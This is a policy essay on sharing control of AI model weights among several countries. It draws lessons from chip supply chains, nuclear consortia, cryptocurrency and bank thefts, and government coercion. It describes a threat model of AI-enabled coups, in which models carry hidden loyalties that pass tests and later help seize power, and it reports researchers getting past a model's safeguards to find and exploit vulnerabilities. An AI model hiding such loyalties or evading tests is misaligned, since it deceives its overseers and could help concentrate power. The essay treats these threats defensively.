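A dispute over Nexperia, which makes much simpler chips such as transistors for carmakers, shows what can happen when two countries each control part of a company. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands but belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It made most of its silicon wafers in Europe, while about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

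On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law to intervene in Nexperia. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites serious governance shortcomings and the risk that the company's products would become unavailable in an emergency. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng. By then China had barred the company's Chinese plants from exporting, and the conflict disrupted supplies to the car industry around the world.

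Because each side could hurt the other, they reached a truce within weeks. IO+ reported that a trade deal between China and the United States allowed the exports to resume. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order and called China's measures a show of goodwill in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

Nexperia itself did not recover. It accuses its Chinese managers of refusing wafer deliveries on normal commercial terms, withholding payments and taking company seals. The Chinese side started looking for other wafers in late 2025 and has restarted the Dongguan plant. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion over the separate supply chain, and Wingtech rejects the allegations, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

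Courts have not been able to reunite the company. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation and left the European managers in control (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia, upholds previous decisions*). On 11 November it ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China, where a Dongguan court had already frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

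Mutual dependence helped to end the export ban, but it also gave both sides a reason to become less dependent. A veto over supplies may therefore be strongest the first time a country uses it. Advanced AI chips would be much harder to replace than transistors, so a similar split could last for years before either side had a good substitute.

### China's rare-earth controls

China has used its own position in the supply chain more broadly. It introduced export controls on certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded them in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October rules covered foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the American rule covers foreign-made chips, and required case-by-case review of supplies for making advanced chips.

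After a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, China suspended the October rules for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The April controls remain in force, so exporters still need licences for seven rare earths, including two used in high-performance magnets.

A related ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A ban on dual-use exports to American military users still applies.

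These short extensions keep the threat in place during trade negotiations. MacAskill's plan gives votes or keys to the countries that make the machines and memory, but China, which is outside his founding group, could still slow the group's chip production by withholding materials. Stockpiles would reduce this danger cheaply, since a factory can store a year's supply of a metal much more easily than a year's supply of chips, which soon go out of date.

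### How far China has got alone

If China could make enough good chips by itself, foreign suppliers would lose their veto over it. China is still far from matching American production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's best chip is about half as powerful as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

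Huawei still relies on foreign parts. Analysts who took apart its leading 2025 chip found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Of the 1.5 million AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese firms can supply. The stockpile of foreign memory will probably run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

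Logic is the longer-term problem. Without EUV machines, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until 2030. Even with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Chinese companies appear to be making faster progress in using domestic chips. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, then went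 back to Nvidia.

A country also doesn't need to match Nvidia's output to train a dangerous model. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). If the whole site worked on one training run as efficiently as the H100s in the earlier example, it would reach Forethought's threshold of 10^27 operations in about a year, or longer with weaker software. Foreign suppliers can therefore keep China behind the frontier for several years, but they can no longer reliably keep it below a fixed threshold.

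### Urenco, Khan and Eurodif

Two European consortia for enriching uranium tried opposite ways of sharing a sensitive technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created Urenco under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970. The partners pooled their designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and built plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and, in the 1980s, Gronau in West Germany. The treaty set up a joint committee of the three governments whose decisions must be unanimous, so each government can block the transfer of technology to another country.

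Urenco later separated the operation of its plants from the technology inside them. A joint company with France's nuclear industry now designs and builds the centrifuges. Plants in France and New Mexico use the centrifuges as "black boxes", so the host country can enrich uranium without learning how to build one. Similarly, AI developers can let customers use a model without giving them the weights.

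The partners' vetoes didn't prevent espionage, and one poorly supervised subcontractor on the centrifuge project exposed the secrets of all three partners. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, started work for the subcontractor, a Dutch firm, in 1972. In 1974 he helped translate secret German designs at Almelo. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and lists of suppliers, and used them to set up the country's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

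Khan still needed years to build factories and buy parts. A person who steals model weights needs only enough suitable chips.

Eurodif protected its technology better but gave its foreign shareholders less security. France hosted the consortium's only plant, at Tricastin, and kept control of the technology. In 1975 Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake, with a right to 10% of the enriched uranium, and lent $1 billion towards construction. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government stopped its payments and cancelled its order. It later asked for the uranium, but France refused.

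The two governments settled their financial dispute in 1991, when France agreed to repay the loan with interest. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium from the plant. In 1987, during the dispute, Iran bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network. A consortium that denies a member its share of the output may therefore strengthen that member's case for building its own programme.

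MacAskill's founders would be in a position like Iran's if they owned chips in American data centres. Their shares would entitle them to computing power, but the United States would control the buildings and the electricity. When assessing its bargaining power, a founder should count only the chips it can physically reach or disable remotely.

### Three ways to divide the chain

Giving each country one stage creates the most vetoes. If the Netherlands makes all the chipmaking machines, Taiwan all the logic chips and South Korea all the memory, any of them can stop the supply of new chips. But a disruption in any one of them would also stop the supply. Suppose the chain has six stages, and each has a 5% chance every year of stopping because of a war, an earthquake or a political dispute. If the stages fail independently, the chance of at least one interruption is 26% a year.

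Adding a second supplier at every stage, in a different country and with enough capacity to replace the first, reduces that chance to about 1.5%. It also weakens the vetoes, since two countries would have to refuse together to block a stage. Duplication is most realistic in fabrication. Samsung and Intel both brought 2nm chips, the most advanced generation, to market in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But they couldn't quickly replace a company with about 90% of advanced production. A second supplier that depends on American equipment also adds no protection against an American ban.

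The third option is to keep the chips in one state and the weights in others. For example, Canada could host the data centres while Japan and Germany kept the encrypted weights and the shares of the key. Canada couldn't open the stored model alone, and the other two couldn't run it without finding chips elsewhere. This works well for a stored model, but a model in daily use would need secure enclaves or divided layers to stop Canada from copying it. Canada could also use its chips to train a new model without the others' permission.

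| Design | Resilience | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|
| One stage per country | Low, since any failure stops new chips | Each country, over new chips only |
| Duplicate suppliers | High, if each has spare capacity | Only countries that refuse together |
| Chips and weights in different states | Moderate, since losing either side stops the model | The weight-holders over opening the model, and the chip host over running it |

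It is probably best to have two suppliers of new chips at each stage of production, preferably in countries that don't depend on the same ally. This gives up some vetoes, but those vetoes are slow to take effect and can harm everyone who needs chips. The project could then concentrate on dividing the chips it already has, by spreading its data centres so that no host state has enough chips for a frontier training run.

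That would be difficult to negotiate, because most of the existing chips are in the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo by about 30 researchers and policy specialists from many institutions, advises a partnership of mid-sized economies to rely as little as possible on computing power that is foreign-owned or located in non-member countries. It accepts that the partners might start by renting, but warns that this creates substantial vulnerabilities over time. For a partnership that can't yet afford its own data centres, a short rental contract with a firm end date would be safer than a large share in a data centre someone else controls.

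## When custodians collude or are deceived together

The best evidence on how quorums fail comes from finance. Banks and cryptocurrency companies have used them for years, thieves attack them constantly, and the losses are usually public. In the worst cases, a rule that seemed to require several parties turned out to depend on one.

### Several keys within one company's reach

Ronin is a blockchain network that the game company Sky Mavis built for Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which locks funds on one network and issues matching tokens on another. In 2022, nine computers called validators controlled the bridge, and any five could approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine.

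Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's token-holders, ran another validator. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, Axie DAO let the company sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), hackers who broke into Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022 could therefore produce five valid approvals. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-backed tokens, worth more than $500 million in total.

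If all the keys Sky Mavis could access count as one party, the nine validators were at most five independent parties, and Sky Mavis could meet the quorum alone.

Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that he couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin's *Back to Building* admits that the company had no proper system for tracking large outflows. Even without such a system, a withdrawal limit of 10,000 ether a day would have kept the thieves to about a third of what they took in those six days.

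Sky Mavis raised the quorum from five to eight, accepting a greater risk of deadlock for more protection against theft. It had chosen five because some validators kept falling out of step with the network. It also started adding validators, aiming for 21 within three months, and planned to require human involvement in very large withdrawals. Extra validators help only if different organisations run them. Checking for old permissions would have been much easier and would probably have prevented this theft.

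In July 2023 more than $127 million left Multichain, another bridge, which had seemed to solve the problem with secure multi-party computation. *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Mohamed Faizal, 2024), a judgment of the Singapore High Court, sets out a customer's claim that Multichain's terms promised servers "incapable of one-person control". The customer argued that the loss was possible because the chief executive had ultimate control of the assets. Multichain didn't defend the case and lost by default, so the judge made no finding on whether the claim was true.

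But Multichain's own statements support much of it. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reports that the servers holding the divided keys ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, known as Zhaojun. His colleagues lost access when Chinese police detained him. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* quotes the team's account of two outflows. An unknown party moved about $130 million on 6–7 July, and Zhaojun's sister moved about $107 million a few days later, apparently to protect it.

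The mathematics of the divided keys may have been perfect, but one party effectively held them all. This was never fixed because the project closed. A custodian of model weights could check for the same weakness by asking each of the other custodians to show who pays for, administers and can log in to the machine that holds their share.

### One screen for every signer

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required at least three people to sign before money could leave its main store of ether. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own accounts. Their approval let North Korean hackers take more than $1.4 billion.

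*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how hackers deceived Bybit's signers, who used a web page from a supplier called Safe. The hackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved the transfer, the page sent a different request to the small device that held his key. After he signed, the page restored the original details, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer. The request they signed replaced the program that controlled the account with one written by the hackers.

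Approving data that you can't read or haven't checked is called blind signing. The signers' devices could have shown that something was different, but only in long strings of code. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said he hadn't checked the data on his device. Even a careful signer might have missed the change, since Bybit had approved a similar-looking operation in January.

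Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all the signers used the same web page. Against someone who controlled that page, three signers gave no more protection than one, and ten would not have helped.

Bybit (2025) moved most of its remaining funds out of Safe's accounts the same day. Safe now rejects a request if the signature doesn't match the details shown. Rivas and colleagues also recommend a simpler account that can only make transfers, and an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. The hackers submitted the finished signatures themselves, so they could have bypassed such a service unless it had its own key.

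### False records at Bangladesh Bank

Thieves had used much the same method against an older system, the SWIFT network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. Normally one employee enters a payment and another approves it. In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers that connected Bangladesh's central bank to SWIFT and sent instructions in its name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

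The Daily Star, citing the security firm Mandiant, reports that the thieves used one official's login to create 35 messages requesting about $951 million. Accounts differ on whether they had one login or two, but the difference matters little if a hacker can collect both from the same network. An FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice describes how the thieves' software also interfered with the bank's electronic records and printed confirmations.

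A printed record of transfers is not independent if it comes from the same computer that the thief controls. According to NDTV's *Software, Printer Issues Delayed Discovery of Bangladesh Heist*, the printer was set up to print every transfer automatically, but on 5 February officials found that the previous day's transfers had not printed, and they couldn't print them manually either.

Institutions outside that computer's reach stopped most of the theft. The New York Fed released only five of the payments, worth $101 million, and a bank in Sri Lanka stopped $20 million of that. The thieves kept $81 million, less than a tenth of what they had requested. They had timed the theft so that weekends in Bangladesh and the United States and a holiday in the Philippines made it hard for the banks to reach one another. A waiting period must therefore include enough working days for somebody in each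 country to respond. SWIFT later introduced mandatory security controls for its customers.

### The Binance theft

The largest of these thefts took place on 29 October 2026. Binance (2026) puts the affected assets at about $6.34 billion, of which it and its partners had frozen or intercepted $2.85 billion by 3 November. The FBI blames North Korea. To prepare, the attackers used fake job interviews and compromised an internal AI tool, among other things.

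Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reports no evidence that anyone stole a private key. Instead, the attackers gained access to an internal service that could request signatures and used it to make payments outside the normal withdrawal process. Dividing a key gives little protection if every machine holding a share signs whatever the same service sends it.

Outsiders can see that one compromised service was enough to make a payment from Binance. But Binance hasn't published how many people or machines had to approve a payment, so outsiders can't compare the written rule with the effective number of parties.

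The divided key also slowed the response. The attackers had used the service to give their own program power over one of Binance's accounts, which it kept after Binance suspended withdrawals. Staff could have revoked this power at once with an ordinary key, but with a divided key they had to develop a special procedure, and they finished about four hours after the first theft. Custodians of a model should write and rehearse the procedure for revoking an approval in advance.

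| Case | Rule on paper | What was enough to break it | Loss | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Authorised staff send each payment | Access to one bank's payment computers | $81 million | Mandatory SWIFT controls |
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 validators | Access to one company's systems | More than $500 million | Quorum of 8, more validators |
| Multichain, 2023 | Divided keys that no one person controls | Apparently one executive's cloud account | At least $127 million | None |
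| Bybit, 2025 | At least 3 signers | One supplier's web page | More than $1.4 billion | Funds moved, signatures checked against requests |
| Binance, 2026 | Unpublished, with at least one divided key | One internal signing service | $6.34 billion affected, partly frozen | Systems rebuilt, stricter controls on the service |

### Reading a request independently

Custodians of an AI model would be even more exposed to blind signing, because nobody can tell whether 2.8 trillion weights or a million lines of code are safe by looking at them. Somebody who approves a bank transfer can at least recognise the amount and the recipient.

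Suppose MacAskill's nine founders receive a firmware update for the 300,000 chips in their project. Their signing devices can show only the update's digital fingerprint, so a custodian who trusts the description on her computer is in the same position as Bybit's signers. To avoid this, the developer could send every founder the source code. Each founder's engineers would compile it on their own machines, calculate the resulting file's fingerprint, and compare it with the one on the signing device. If someone had tampered with the developer's page, the fingerprints wouldn't match. This method requires code that always compiles to exactly the same file, which programmers can arrange but often don't.

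Custodians should also use signing programs written by different teams. To keep any one flaw from affecting more than three custodians, they would need at least three programs, each used by no more than three custodians. This costs more than buying one good product, but Bybit's signers all relied on the same good product and were deceived together.

A licence for a training run is easier to check because it can be short. The signing device could show the computing budget, data centres, code fingerprint and end date in plain words, and reject anything in another format. Changes to firmware or to the list of custodians should need different keys. One mistaken approval cost Bybit so much because its account accepted the same three signatures for an everyday transfer and for a command that replaced the account's own program.

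None of this shows that a model is safe. A matching fingerprint proves only that the file awaiting approval is the one the testers examined. The founders can't check the training by repeating it, because that would take another 77 days on all 300,000 chips, and tiny differences in the order of calculations could still produce different weights. They would have to rely on tests, and each founder should keep some of its test questions secret from the developer and the other founders.

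Limiting the size of each action reduces the damage from a mistake. The founders could run new firmware on 3,000 chips for a week before approving it for the other 297,000. They can't decrypt a model in stages like this, because whoever opens the file gets all of it. For decryption, a waiting period is therefore more useful than a size limit.

### Reviewers that share an AI model

Governments will probably ask AI models to help check code that is too long for their own experts to read. Suppose a reviewing model has a one-in-ten chance of missing a planted flaw, and custodians approve whatever it passes. If all nine custodians use the same model, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the six approvals needed. If three unrelated models each advise three custodians, the attacker has to fool at least two of them, and the chance falls to 2.8%. With nine unrelated models, it would be 0.006%.

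Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, however. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Nine custodians who each pick one of the best models might therefore get much less protection than they expect.

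If the company asking for approval also supplies the AI that checks its request, it can mislead the custodians as Safe's web page misled Bybit's signers. Each founder should run its reviewing model on its own machines and test it regularly with flaws its own engineers have planted. At least some founders should use a different method, such as having human experts read the most sensitive few thousand lines.

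### When custodians break the rules on purpose

No one has shown that a quorum of custodians willingly broke the rules together in any of these five cases. This is weak evidence that collusion is rare, because collusion produces valid signatures and normal-looking logs, and the custodians may be the only people who know what they agreed to.

Separate software and independent readings don't stop people who understand what they are signing. Delays are more useful because they give the other parties time to respond. If the release of a model's weights takes effect 60 days after approval, the three founders who weren't part of the plan can go to court, warn the public or cut off their share of the project's chips.

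A delay works only if colluding custodians can't bypass the official procedure. Six founders who keep their Shamir shares on cards could meet privately, rebuild the key and decrypt a copy of the weights without logging a request or waiting. It would be better to keep the shares in sealed devices, from more than one manufacturer, that take part in decryption only after the waiting period.

Rotation makes it harder to corrupt individual officials. Suppose each founding country has four key officers, one of whom is corrupt, and the scheme randomly draws one officer per country for each decision. The chance of drawing at least six corrupt officers is about 1%. But if the conspirators could try every week, they would have a 41% chance of succeeding within a year. The scheme should therefore limit how often anyone can make a sensitive request, and investigate failed requests.

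Changing keys often has limits too. Chainflip, another cryptocurrency network, divided its signing key among 150 validators, required 100 of them to sign, and replaced the key every three days. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Assume it's cooked* reports that a thief still took about $12 million in a transaction signed with that key. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed but hadn't published an explanation. Replacing a key doesn't help if whatever exposed the old one also exposes the new one.

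Rotation also does little when governments themselves collude, because each government chooses its own officers.

### Coups that need few people

A plot by six governments sounds unlikely partly because it would normally involve so many people. Presidents need lawyers to write the orders, engineers to run the machines and soldiers to guard the building, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist.

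Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that advanced AI could remove this protection. It describes three ways a very small group, or even one person, might take over a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its models, so that they pass their tests and later help him seize power. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to extremely capable models for hacking, weapons design and planning.

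If AI systems do most of the work in the founders' governments, the six approvals needed to decrypt a model may represent the decisions of just six leaders. The quorum would be the same, but far fewer people could object. A founder could guard against this by dividing its key between the government and a court or parliamentary committee that the leader can't dismiss.

Secret loyalties are harder to deal with because they require no collusion among the custodians. All nine founders could examine a model, find nothing wrong and approve it for their armies in good faith. If its developer had hidden a loyalty in it, the founders would have repeated the mistake of Bybit's signers, with far worse consequences. Forethought recommends auditing models for such loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The second recommendation conflicts with MacAskill's plan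 to give one project a monopoly on AGI development. Competition between several companies within the project could reduce the danger, provided they didn't all use the same training code or the same model to check their work.

Joint control helps against exclusive access. If nine governments can use the same model and see how the others use it, a small group in one of them has less advantage. But the custodians would have to monitor daily use as well as the decisions that need a vote, because a group planning a coup might need only a few weeks of unrestricted access.

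### Paying people to report a plot

The founders could also offer a large reward and immunity to the first person who reports a conspiracy. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe similarly grant immunity to the first cartel member to confess, and many of their cases have started with such a confession.

Suppose an organiser has to recruit six people, and each has a 20% chance of reporting him. He has a 26% chance of recruiting all six without being reported. If a reward raises each person's chance of reporting him to 40%, his chance of success falls to about 5%. A higher quorum makes rewards more effective, because the organiser has to approach more people.

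But real plotters approach friends, relatives and people who already share their aims rather than recruiting at random, and they might wait years for the right six to hold office. What they stand to gain could also be worth far more than any reward for reporting the plot. A reward of $50 million won't tempt a general who expects to help rule a country, and a government has even less reason to want the money. If the general thinks the plot will succeed anyway, reporting it may only get him arrested by the people he reported.

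AI makes rewards for reporting even less effective because fewer people have to know the secret. If each accomplice has the same 40% chance of reporting the organiser, one who needs a single accomplice instead of six keeps the secret 60% of the time. Money won't motivate his AI systems, so developers would have to train them to refuse to help and to alert someone outside the group.

Rewards can also encourage false accusations. A founder that wanted to remove a rival's key officer could pay someone to accuse her, and the project might suspend several honest custodians just when it needed their approval. Payment should depend on evidence that an independent court accepts, and an accusation alone shouldn't change the quorum. The money should be held in several countries so that no suspected government can withhold it. With those precautions, a reward is probably worth offering because it costs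 little unless somebody claims it, but it doesn't justify a lower quorum.

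## When a government coerces a custodian

A custodian who would turn down any bribe may still obey a court order. Governments can fine a company, cut it off from its customers, or jail its staff, often lawfully. They can demand that a custodian approve an action, refuse one, or keep silent about what is happening.

### Approve, refuse or keep silent

Under the 6-of-9 rule in MacAskill's plan, a government has to coerce six founders to decrypt the model against everyone else's wishes, but only four to keep it locked. If the quorum were raised to eight, the government would have to coerce eight founders to decrypt the model, but only two to keep it locked.

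A government that can coerce several custodians is a shared weakness like any other, so six-key decryption can withstand the coercion of three of the nine founders. A quorum of five would raise that limit to four, the most any quorum allows.

For stored weights, a forced refusal is still the lesser harm, so a quorum that is too high is better than one that is too low.

A quorum of any size does not protect against a demand for silence, because a government has to silence only the custodians it has coerced. Suppose a government secretly forces five founders to approve a request. The sixth signs because the other five seem to have examined the request and found nothing wrong. She would probably refuse if she knew they had signed under orders.

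### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

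At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that it now needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick gave no reason and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

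Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The Commerce Department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply these powers to every foreign person in the world.

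The legal basis was uncertain, because someone who sends a question to a model never receives its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to treat a model's answer as a release of the technology behind it. But Anthropic complied the same evening. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued instead on 23 June.

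The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow, and its later tests showed that several weaker models, including one with open weights, could find the same vulnerabilities.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after almost 19 days. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious misuse and computing power for research.

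Other developers noticed, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request. It reportedly got approval for a broad release on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the president's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but kept it secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Anyone planning a multinational scheme with an American developer would first need to know whether the framework prevents such sharing.

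### Stopping a model and taking its weights

The government stopped Fable by sending one letter to one company. Anthropic's own staff carried out the order, so the government didn't have to enter a data centre or find the weights. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the order also forced Anthropic to cut off allied governments. If MacAskill's project had been serving the model through American companies, a similar letter could have stopped it, no matter how many foreign founders wanted to keep it running.

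The case is much weaker evidence about governments taking weights. Lutnick restricted who could use the models and did not ask for a copy. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the weights of such models never leave American territory. The power to forbid exports does not include the power to take property, so a government would need a different law to take the weights.

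In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. This 1950 law lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

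Anthropic refused, and Hegseth carried out the first threat. In August the court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. A month later a different court upheld the Pentagon's designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked that court to reconsider.

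Because Hegseth didn't use the Defense Production Act, it remains unclear whether a court would let the government demand the weights. The dispute also shows that contractual limits offer little protection, since Anthropic could not technically enforce its restrictions on the Pentagon's version of Claude or directly see how the military used it. A custodian that wants to be able to refuse has to withhold something the government needs, such as a share of a key.

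Export law could also obstruct a scheme before it starts. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to a model's weights, unlike access to its answers, probably counts as a release of technology. An American developer might therefore need a licence to give a German custodian a copy. American rules exempt some unclassified technology that stays encrypted from end to end, but handing over the means to decrypt it can require the same licence as the technology itself. It is unclear whether a single Shamir share, which reveals nothing alone, would count as a means of decryption.

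### SWIFT and its two data centres

Financial institutions have faced all three demands for decades. SWIFT, the payment network that the Bangladesh Bank thieves misused, is a cooperative under Belgian law. It used to store every message in both the Netherlands and Virginia, so that one site could take over if the other failed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the Virginia data, and SWIFT handed over records that included payments between Europeans. A few central banks knew, but the public did not until American newspapers reported it in June 2006. Belgium's privacy commission then found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law.

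In response, SWIFT changed its storage in 2010 so that messages between European banks stayed in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The United States could no longer get them just by serving a subpoena in Virginia, so it had to negotiate. Under an agreement with the European Union that took effect that August, the Treasury can still request European data, but Europol, the EU's police agency, must first check each request. Moving the data gave European governments some control over its disclosure.

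The move did not stop governments from making SWIFT cut off customers. In March 2012 the EU banned SWIFT from serving Iranian banks it had sanctioned, and SWIFT disconnected them. Most regained access in 2016, after the nuclear deal with Iran. When the United States restored its own sanctions in November 2018, it threatened to penalise SWIFT unless it disconnected blacklisted banks again. Although the EU had just forbidden European companies to comply with those sanctions, SWIFT suspended the banks, citing the stability of the financial system. It had far more to lose from being shut out of the American market than from breaking the European rule. The EU restored its own sanctions on Iran in September 2025, which largely removed the conflict.

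### Russian assets and Venezuelan gold

Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments, has roughly €190 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. The EU prohibited transactions with these assets in 2022. Until late 2025 the freeze would have lapsed unless all 27 member states renewed it every six months, so Hungary alone could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU used emergency economic powers to make the freeze open-ended, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. If the members disagree now, the money stays frozen instead of being released.

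Russia can't reach the assets in Belgium, but it can punish Euroclear in Russia, so Euroclear would be penalised whichever government it obeyed. Russian courts have let claimants seize Euroclear's assets in Russia, and in December 2025 the central bank sued it in Moscow for about 18 trillion roubles.

The Bank of England has withheld about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold without a direct order from ministers. In 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's president instead of Nicolás Maduro. Each man appointed people to run the Venezuelan central bank's affairs, and each side claimed the gold. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that British courts had to accept the government's choice of president. The opposition dissolved Guaidó's interim government at the start of 2023, but the gold was still in London in January 2026, when American forces captured Maduro and Britain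 declined to recognise his successor's government.

A host state may therefore be able to decide who speaks for a foreign custodian without tampering with the locks. If two rival governments claimed South Korea's key to MacAskill's model, an American court might follow the US government's view of which was legitimate. The founders could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on an international tribunal to settle such disputes, and by programming the signing devices to accept only replacements the tribunal approves.

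### Mapping a custodian's exposure

The United States had more power over SWIFT than its Belgian address suggested, so a designer has to look at everything a custodian depends on. Suppose the Swiss foundation from the earlier example gives the following answers about its dependencies.

| Link | The foundation's answer | Who has a hold | What that government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Switzerland | Switzerland | Issue a court order or change the law |
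| Parent company | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| Staff | An American technical director in Geneva | United States, Switzerland | Prosecute her for breaking sanctions or export law |
| Hosting | A server rented from Amazon in Frankfurt | United States, Germany | Order Amazon to copy the data or end the service |
| Currency | An endowment in dollars | United States | Block its payments |
| Suppliers | Signing software from a British company | Britain | Secretly order changes to the program |

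The foundation is Swiss, but the United States can coerce it in three separate ways. Cutting off its access to dollars wouldn't reveal its share of the key but might persuade the trustees to cooperate. Copying the Frankfurt server might reveal the share directly. The designer should therefore go through the table once for each demand. The cheapest improvements for this foundation are to move the share onto a device in its own building and keep a year's expenses in Swiss francs.

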